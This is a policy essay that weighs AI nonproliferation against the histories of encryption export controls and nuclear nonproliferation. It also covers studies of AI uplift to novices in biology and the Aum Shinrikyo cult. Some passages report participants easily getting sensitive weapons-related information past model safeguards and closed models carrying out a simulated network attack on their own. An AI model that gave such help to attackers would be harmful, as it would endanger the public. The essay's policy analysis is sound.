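The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, then abandoned most of the restrictions in January 2000. Foreign competition and free speech hampered these controls, and both are also obstacles to licensing open-weight models. People who doubt that anyone can control AI models often cite this history. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, use it to warn against AI nonproliferation in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

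### Strong encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, armies, diplomats and spies had nearly all the good encryption. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open network. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on such research. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts that the committee studying the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers.

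But the government could still control exports. US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company generally needed a State Department license that named the product and the customer. The department could refuse even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere. It also treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export.

From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years to try all the 56-bit keys used in the government's own standard. Banks could usually get licenses for stronger products.

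The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded, partly from discussions with senior officials, that the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read fewer and fewer messages in the long run. Licensing also let them see what companies were building and gave them some influence over it. Since the aim was delay, the end of the controls in 2000 does not by itself show that they failed.

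### PGP, Clipper and the lawsuits

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export limit. Zimmermann said he would share it only with fellow Americans, but the program quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the book.

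The Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption readable to the police. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give it to investigators with legal authorization. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough chips to sway the market. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only 2 of 320 public comments supported the plan. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the investigators' access and keep the strong encryption.

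Officials then tried to trade export permission for access to keys. In October 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if the companies promised to build products from which a third party could recover the keys. The European Commission rejected such schemes in 1997, and the US dropped the condition a year later.

Meanwhile, three Americans challenged the export rules in court. Phil Karn had asked to export a book containing encryption source code and a floppy disk containing the same code. The State Department allowed the book and refused the disk, and a judge in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit.

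Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success when he sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech. She later held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking), because they set no deadline for a decision and gave the applicant no way to appeal to a court. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, but the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

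The government relaxed the rules in stages. It took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and freed most 56-bit products for export in 1998. The rules of January 2000 allowed exports of retail encryption of any strength and exempted open-source code. Restrictions on exports to foreign governments and sanctioned countries remained.

### Why the controls ended

PGP showed that the government could not stop people from copying a program. But few people used PGP, because it was hard to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, later said the agency would gladly have accepted a guarantee that no company earning more than $10 million a year would write encryption software. The agency expected smaller developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Good encryption in products that everybody already used was a greater threat to the NSA.

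Foreign suppliers could also provide strong encryption. An industry survey in 1993 counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. A George Washington University study cited by Kehl and colleagues found that by 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products, and that these were on average as good as American ones. Restricting American companies therefore sent some customers to foreign suppliers.

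This gave American companies their best argument. A 1998 study projected that the controls would cost the economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen former officials, executives and campaigners for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and concluded that fear of losing foreign markets did most to end the government's plans for access to keys. Microsoft led the lobbying. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody examined the industry's claim closely, and that foreign customers might have accepted a system in which their own governments held the keys. A bill to relax the export rules still attracted 258 sponsors in the House, a clear majority, but it never became law.

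The interviewees disagreed about how much the courts mattered. A former NSA technical director called the rulings the main driver of the government's retreat. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said policy papers never treated the cases as important. A dozen people's memories after more than 20 years are weak evidence, and the interviews were about access to keys, not the export rules. The courts may have mattered more to the export rules, since the appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House announced it would lift most of those rules.

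### What the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau criticize the controls but call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption abroad and in the United States. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second version with stronger encryption for Americans was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that they were getting the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere.

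Nobody has measured how long export controls delayed the adoption of strong encryption. Nine years passed between the release of PGP and the rules that let companies freely export equally strong encryption in retail products. Adoption would have taken some of that time anyway, because online shopping was new and encryption was difficult to build into other software.

The delay mostly affected people who used whatever software came with their computers. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get PGP or a foreign product. The delay still suited the NSA, whose equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. As long as few people encrypted their messages, encryption marked a message as interesting. If most people had used even weak encryption, the agency would have had far more to store and sort.

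Controls on AI misuse have to do nearly the opposite, because they fail if the few people planning an attack obtain a dangerous capability, even if millions of ordinary customers go without it. The encryption controls presumably caught some careless criminals, who used the same weak products as everyone else. But the controls' success at delaying general adoption is little evidence of whether similar controls would stop a determined attacker.

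### The weaknesses found in 2015

The export rules also did damage long after they ended. To comply with them, companies had built "export-grade" encryption into browsers and servers, including weak public keys for setting up secure connections. Public keys work differently from the 40-bit keys and must be much longer to be secure, but the rules had limited them to 512 bits.

In March 2015 researchers found that many devices and websites still accepted the weak keys. An attack they named FREAK let someone who could intercept a connection force a vulnerable browser to use a 512-bit key, crack the key within hours, and steal passwords. Kehl and colleagues report that FREAK affected traffic between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands or even millions of websites. In May researchers disclosed a similar attack, Logjam. The controls were still making Americans less secure 15 years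 after the government relaxed them.

This harm came from making companies sell a deliberately weak security product. Limiting who can buy a chip or use a hosted model doesn't leave a hidden flaw in other people's computers. Such limits can still weaken defenders while they last, as when members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June 2026. But those members could use the model again once officials allowed it, whereas engineers had to find and remove the old export-grade keys.

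### Where the comparison with AI holds

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a power company's network. An AI model that finds software flaws can help either an attacker or a defender. The case for letting everyone have encryption is therefore stronger than the case for letting everyone have the most capable hacking model. This difference affects whether control is worthwhile more than whether it can work.

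The difference between encryption and AI that matters most for the feasibility of controls is who can make the product. Zimmermann was a newcomer to cryptography, and Junger, a law professor, wrote an encryption program for his students. Nobody can train a frontier AI model alone. Training one takes large numbers of advanced chips from very few suppliers, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium holds for copying a model but not for frontier training. The encryption controls also faced 143 foreign products in 1993, whereas the foreign open-weight models closest to the frontier come mainly from three Chinese companies. As training costs fall, more developers will be able to train such models, which will gradually make AI more like encryption.

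Finished model weights resemble PGP in that anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government can restrict AI chips or the decision to publish. The encryption controls had no equivalent of the chips, because people could write the software on any ordinary computer.

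The commercial pressure is similar. Microsoft, which led the lobbying in the 1990s, also led the July 2026 letter defending open weights. But this time the companies that sell closed models have different interests, so the government would not face the nearly united opposition it met over encryption.

### Are model weights speech?

The encryption cases give only limited support for the claim in *The Open Weight Paradox* that protecting code as speech creates "genuine constitutional barriers" to restricting published weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether the same protection covers the object code that a computer runs.

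Rozenshtein argues that weights are more like object code than source code, because even an expert cannot learn what a model does by reading them. PGP's source code fit in a book that a programmer could study. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion parameters would fill about two billion pages, at two characters per parameter and 3,000 characters a page.

Courts can also uphold restrictions on code that counts as speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. A court could treat a limit on transferring weights the same way. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a restriction that keeps people from using AI models at all, or one applied to a person who publishes weights to protest regulation.

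An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they consist of. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that a restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues instead that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. He says that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source, and that a company makes protected editorial decisions when it chooses training data and guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether such answers are communication between people, since a model can give an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer would reject. It accepts that the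 First Amendment could still rule out some AI laws. Barthold's argument is strongest against rules about what a model may tell its users. It is weaker against a ban on publishing weights, because people could still get the same answers from a hosted model unless the government restricted that too.

No court has settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers this unclear, but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. Bernstein's case suggests two of them: a deadline for officials to decide and prompt review by a court. Both would protect developers from favoritism and endless delay, even if judges eventually decided that weights are not speech.

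They would not remove the hardest problem, which is that a court has to decide whether a developer who is refused a license may publish while the case continues. If the court allows publication, the case becomes pointless, because nobody can recall the weights. But forbidding it would silence the developer, perhaps for months, before any court had ruled on whether the government had the right to do so.

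## The record of nuclear nonproliferation

Nuclear nonproliferation is the main precedent for central control of dangerous AI, and encryption is the main precedent against it. Nuclear technology has repeatedly spread despite the nonproliferation regime since the 1960s, yet far fewer countries have the bomb than people once feared. Scholars disagree about how much credit the regime deserves for this, and AI researchers disagree about how far its success could be repeated with AI.

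### Kennedy's warning and the count today

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with as many as 25.

By 1975 about seven states had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, and Israel had built weapons without announcing them. Pakistan and North Korea followed later, bringing today's total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

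Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said this would happen "unless we are successful", so his numbers were more a warning than a forecast. Some countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. Canada took part in the American wartime project and had the reactors and scientists to build a weapon, but did not. Controls therefore can't be credited with the whole difference between 25 and nine.

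The abandoned programs are better evidence. About 30 countries have at least explored building a bomb and ten have built one, though counts vary because governments kept the work secret. Roughly 20 countries therefore stopped along the way, some after little more than studying the idea. Sweden worked on a bomb until the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, Argentina and Brazil ended their rival programs around 1990, and Libya gave up its program in 2003.

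### How the regime works

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to work toward disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes this as a two-tier bargain, which Argentina criticized as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Nearly every country joined anyway. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn.

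To check the promise, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh the nuclear material each country declares, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency assumes that a country needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to make a first bomb from highly enriched uranium. It aims to verify stocks of highly enriched uranium every month. Inspectors can't physically stop a government from taking the material, but they can alert other governments early enough for them to respond.

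Supplier controls make fissile material harder to produce. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export licenses. Exporters also offer countries an alternative to making their own nuclear fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that, under arrangements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

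Security guarantees reduce the demand for bombs. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. The same guarantees gave Washington leverage. In the mid-1970s it threatened to reconsider its alliance with South Korea unless Seoul canceled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, which Seoul then did. Governments have used sanctions and sometimes force against countries without such an ally. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

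### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites. During the 1980s it also ran a secret weapons program with thousands of employees, partly in other buildings at a research center the inspectors visited. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and had little practical means of looking for anything else. Some of the program's equipment enriched uranium by an electromagnetic method from the 1940s, which American scientists had described publicly and exporters no longer watched closely. Inspectors discovered the extent of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places in the countries that accept it.

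The largest leak of technology came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over this in 1979, but restored it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

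From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya also bought a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its program two months later.

One customer, Libya, never had a working enrichment plant, even though it bought designs, parts and a weapon blueprint. Another, Iran, received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and took almost two decades to start enriching uranium. After nearly 40 years, it still has no known bomb. Stolen knowledge saved these countries a lot of research, but they still had to make thousands of precise machines work together for years.

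North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, although North Korea was secretly pursuing enrichment. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught the violation 14 years before the test, but other governments did not stop the program, because an attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul.

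CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a strong record, but North Korea extracted some of its plutonium while it was a member, and the treaty's withdrawal clause gave it a legal way to finish building weapons.

### How much the treaty caused

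NPT members pursue nuclear weapons less often than nonmembers. This could mean that the treaty restrains them, or that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons are more willing to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that tried to separate these explanations. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

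Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with nonmembers matched on this and other measures. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

The matching works only if the researchers can measure how much each government wants a bomb, and governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot account for everything, but their tests suggest that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because governments don't join the treaty at random. The small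 number of nuclear programs and the uncertainty about their dates make the problem worse, since reclassifying a few cases can change a result.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers a different explanation in *Botching the Bomb* (2012). All seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans attributes this slowdown mostly to bad management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and engineers to cooperate for years, and many of the later projects belonged to dictators who interfered and frightened the staff. Iraq, for example, made slow progress despite heavy spending and competent scientists.

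The mismanagement Hymans identifies is a real cause, but 1970 was also the year the treaty took effect, so the slowdown fits both explanations. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a country that has to buy parts through smugglers, hide its factories and replace faulty components needs better managers than one that can order everything openly. Mismanagement doesn't explain why South Korea and Taiwan stopped, since both ran large industrial projects well.

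The regime therefore probably prevented several countries from getting the bomb and delayed others by years, though nobody can say how many. Hymans's argument is less reassuring about AI, because a badly run organization can download a frontier model even if it is unable to train one.

### The cost of enforcement, up to the war with Iran

Enforcing nonproliferation with military force can be very expensive, especially when governments act on bad information. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had revived its nuclear program, but investigators found no such program.

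Iran shows how force can undermine inspection. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

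The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. But Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA had put the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency associates with a first bomb. A year and a half after the strikes, inspectors cannot say where this uranium is.

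Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying that no change should be expected while the present situation lasts. Iran also says it will not discuss inspections under threat of attack. A government with something to hide might take this position, but so might one that has just lost several nuclear sites to bombing and wants to protect the others.

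The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader. *The costs of the Iran war* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that by mid-June the war had killed more than 3,000 Iranians, about 3,700 people in Lebanon, 26 Israelis and 13 members of the US military. It also cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion. Not all of these deaths and expenses can be attributed to nonproliferation, because the attackers had other aims and many of their targets were missile sites, air defenses and military headquarters. But they also hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

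A preliminary deal in June would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, the Associated Press reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The deal collapsed within weeks. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) describes a later Qatari plan under which Washington would lift its naval blockade and release frozen funds, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. At the start of December, President Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and the blockade continued, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

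Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb without the attacks. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, perhaps by years, but they also gave other governments a reason to think that a country without a bomb is easier to attack than one with a bomb, such as North Korea.

### Uranium, chips and weights

A government might control two parts of AI, the chips and the model weights. The chips resemble nuclear technology in some ways, but the weights hardly resemble it at all, so supporters and critics of the nuclear analogy are often arguing about different things.

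| | Weapons-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, almost for free |
| Amount that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | Many thousands to train a frontier model | One copy |
| Civilian demand | Very small | Very large | Very large |
| Change over time | Need per bomb fairly stable | More computing per dollar each year | Smaller models reach the same ability |

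AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the analogy. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them, and argues that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, according to the article, but they are smuggled on a large scale, and Chinese companies are likely to replace foreign suppliers in time.

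Klyman and Piliero are also critics, but they give the best reason to take the comparison with chips seriously. A bomb and an advanced model both require finite physical inputs that only a few actors can produce or obtain in quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues propose recording where every advanced chip is and sending inspectors to check, which would be a form of material accounting. Such a system should catch discrepancies like the one at issue in the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

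A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because its owner can use it repeatedly to make the dangerous product. This makes chips easier to control in one respect, because small losses matter less. A nuclear inspector has to worry about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but 25 smuggled chips are far too few to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled to China was only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, whereas losing the same share of the world's weapons-grade uranium would be a catastrophe.

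Civilian demand is a harder problem. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, so a ban on weapons-grade material takes very little away from the public. Klyman and Piliero say AI has no equivalent line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why Iran's program has been so contentious. But the nuclear line is still much clearer than any in AI. Selling a country access to a hosted model is the closest AI equivalent to supplying it with reactor fuel, since it provides the benefits without handing over the weights. Many customers would accept that, but others would not want to depend on a foreign supplier, just as some countries insisted on enriching their own uranium.

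Nuclear technology has also changed much more slowly than AI. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide than it was in the huge plants of the 1940s, which helped make Khan's business possible. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and inspectors have used the same 25-kilogram figure for decades. AI is much closer to Toner's imaginary history, in which a bomb needs less uranium every year.

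The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an AI model can be copied. Libya had a bomb design and crates of centrifuge parts and still could not make a weapon, but someone who downloads a model has the finished product. Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng, nonproliferation researchers, concluded after the rise of DeepSeek that safeguards like those used for nuclear technology could no longer prevent terrorists from misusing AI. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes a global tax on AI products, set according to how much each could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or keep the most dangerous models private. It would share many of licensing's difficulties, because officials would still have to test models before release and countries would have to penalize those that did not take part. Controlling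 which models are published has more potential than Pan and Cheng allow. They wrote that training a powerful model was no longer limited to billion-dollar companies, but near the frontier it still is.

AI Frontiers also rejects the nuclear framework because a bomb has a binary value, in that even an old and crude one transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. But gradual value also makes partial control more useful. Cutting a country's arsenal from 100 bombs to 50 barely changes how much others fear it, while halving its computing power roughly halves the number of AI agents it can run. A threshold matters more for misuse by small groups, since a model either can or cannot help them complete an attack they could not manage alone.

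Finally, governments had time to fix the nuclear regime after its failures. Supplier countries organized after India's test, and inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret program. In 2004, soon after the exposure of Khan's network, the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw the spread of nuclear weapons to non-state groups. These changes could still affect the next case because a bomb program usually takes many years. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so the rules for AI would have to be in place before the first serious leak.

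## Keeping dangerous AI from states and from non-state groups

Governments built the nuclear regime mainly to restrain one another, whereas supporters of AI nonproliferation often worry more about terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, do not expect the controls they propose to stop a superpower. A control that fails against a state can still stop a small group, because the two have different ways of evading it.

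### What an attacker needs

A serious attack with AI requires a model, the computing power to run it, and enough skill to act on its answers. A biological attack also requires materials and a laboratory. Any large plot requires an organization that can work for months or years without alerting the police.

China has all of these. Its companies train models that trail the frontier by months, and they can distill American models or try to steal their weights. North Korea cannot train such a model, but it has laboratories, spies and professional hackers, who stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from a single exchange in 2025. A small group usually has to rely on a model that someone else releases, sells or leaks. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each control hinders each of these actors.

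| Control | China | North Korea | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced chips | Slow its largest clusters | Slow any large cluster | Almost no effect |
| Security for model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes theft harder | Can stop most attempts |
| Checks on customers of closed models | Little effect, since it has its own models | Large effect until an open equivalent appears | Large effect until an open equivalent appears |
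| Limits on publishing weights | Little effect | Large effect | Largest effect |
| Controls on pathogens and laboratory supplies | Almost no effect | Some effect | Large effect |

North Korea depends on other people's models, as a small group does, but is like China in nearly every other respect. An open release may therefore help a poor but well-organized state more than anyone else, because such a state already has people who can use the model.

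States and non-state groups also differ in how they respond to threats. A government has territory and a population to protect, so it has reason to fear retaliation, and a pandemic it started could kill its own citizens. These risks may not deter an apocalyptic cult. But states routinely attack each other's networks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, warns that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest security threat to the United States and its allies. Keeping models from terrorists would not reduce that threat.

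### One downloaded model

Running one copy of even a very large model takes few chips by the standards of export control. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 38 of them could hold the three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One smuggler reportedly charged $50,000 for an H100, and at that price 38 would cost $1.9 million. A compressed copy or a smaller model would need far fewer chips, and a group could rent them by the hour.

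The November 2026 rule on rented chips covers only Chinese companies. Lowering its threshold by a factor of 20, to 38 chips, would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses. Chip controls, however well officials enforce them, therefore cannot do much about a group running one downloaded model.

The same controls can have some effect against a state. China's agencies already employ skilled hackers, so a model mainly lets them attack more targets at once, and their supply of chips limits how many copies they can run. A group without a skilled hacker, however, gets most of the benefit from the first copy.

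Publishing a model's weights matters most for the weakest attackers. If the weights weren't published, a group could still try to get access to the closed model, as the hobbyists who reached Mythos Preview did, but the company could cut it off. The weakest attackers are also the least able to use what they download, so the danger depends on how much a model can make up for their lack of skill.

### Novices in a laboratory

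Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

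The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which supplies to use. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with it and 55 percent without it, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

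So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). This is good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but a twofold one remains plausible.

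Unlike terrorists, the participants did not have to build a laboratory, buy suspicious supplies or hide. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined group might have years, and they could not practice at home or divide the work among themselves.

The age of the models matters more. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The companies had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so participants had roughly the help an open-weight model of the same ability would give. If open-weight models have followed closed ones at the usual lag, anyone has been able to download such models since about early 2026. The trial is therefore reassuring about models that are already public, but it is much weaker evidence about the closed models that controls could still keep from attackers.

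Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices made the results worse. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

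Together, the two studies suggest that a model can replace much of an attacker's knowledge but, at least in 2025, little of his manual skill. Hacking requires hardly any manual skill. Closed models have completed a simulated attack on a corporate network without human help, and an attacker who can start one does not have to understand each step. Control over models therefore matters more for hacking than for biology, because a model can supply most of what a hacking group lacks. In biology, a government can also control pathogens and laboratory supplies.

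### A rich cult that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to hasten the apocalypse, had far more money and time than the participants in the trial. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons program as the most extensive known outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. The head of the biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

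Bleek draws on Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), whose *Aum Shinrikyo* uses interviews with the cult's former leaders and letters from them. In 1990 members sprayed large volumes of what they hoped was botulinum toxin near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax. As far as anyone knows, neither substance harmed anyone. One member reportedly fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

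Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. It had avoided buying from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could trace the purchase, and used soil samples and a vaccine strain of anthrax instead. If so, simple record-keeping by suppliers helped defeat a group that had plenty of money, although it didn't stop the cult from trying.

A modern AI model could have pointed out some of Aum's mistakes, but it might not have fixed the organization. Aum's leader changed projects on a whim, and its members took apart their facilities when they wrongly expected a police raid. Two members also said they had known their anthrax was a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering, so they lacked ability more than information. Bleek cautions against generalizing from one very strange case and points out that the cult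 kept trying after each failure. Better advice would help such a group most by shortening each round of trial and error.

Aum did succeed with chemical weapons. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study of the cult, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). AI models are good at supplying and explaining written instructions, so the weak result in the biology trial may not carry over to chemical weapons, which no comparable trial has tested.

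The police also missed a chance to stop the cult. Neighbors complained about the smell from its anthrax experiments, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. An organization large enough to build such weapons is hard to hide, and smaller groups, which are more likely to go unnoticed, have fewer people to do the work. AI could weaken this protection if models replaced many of the specialists a plot now needs.

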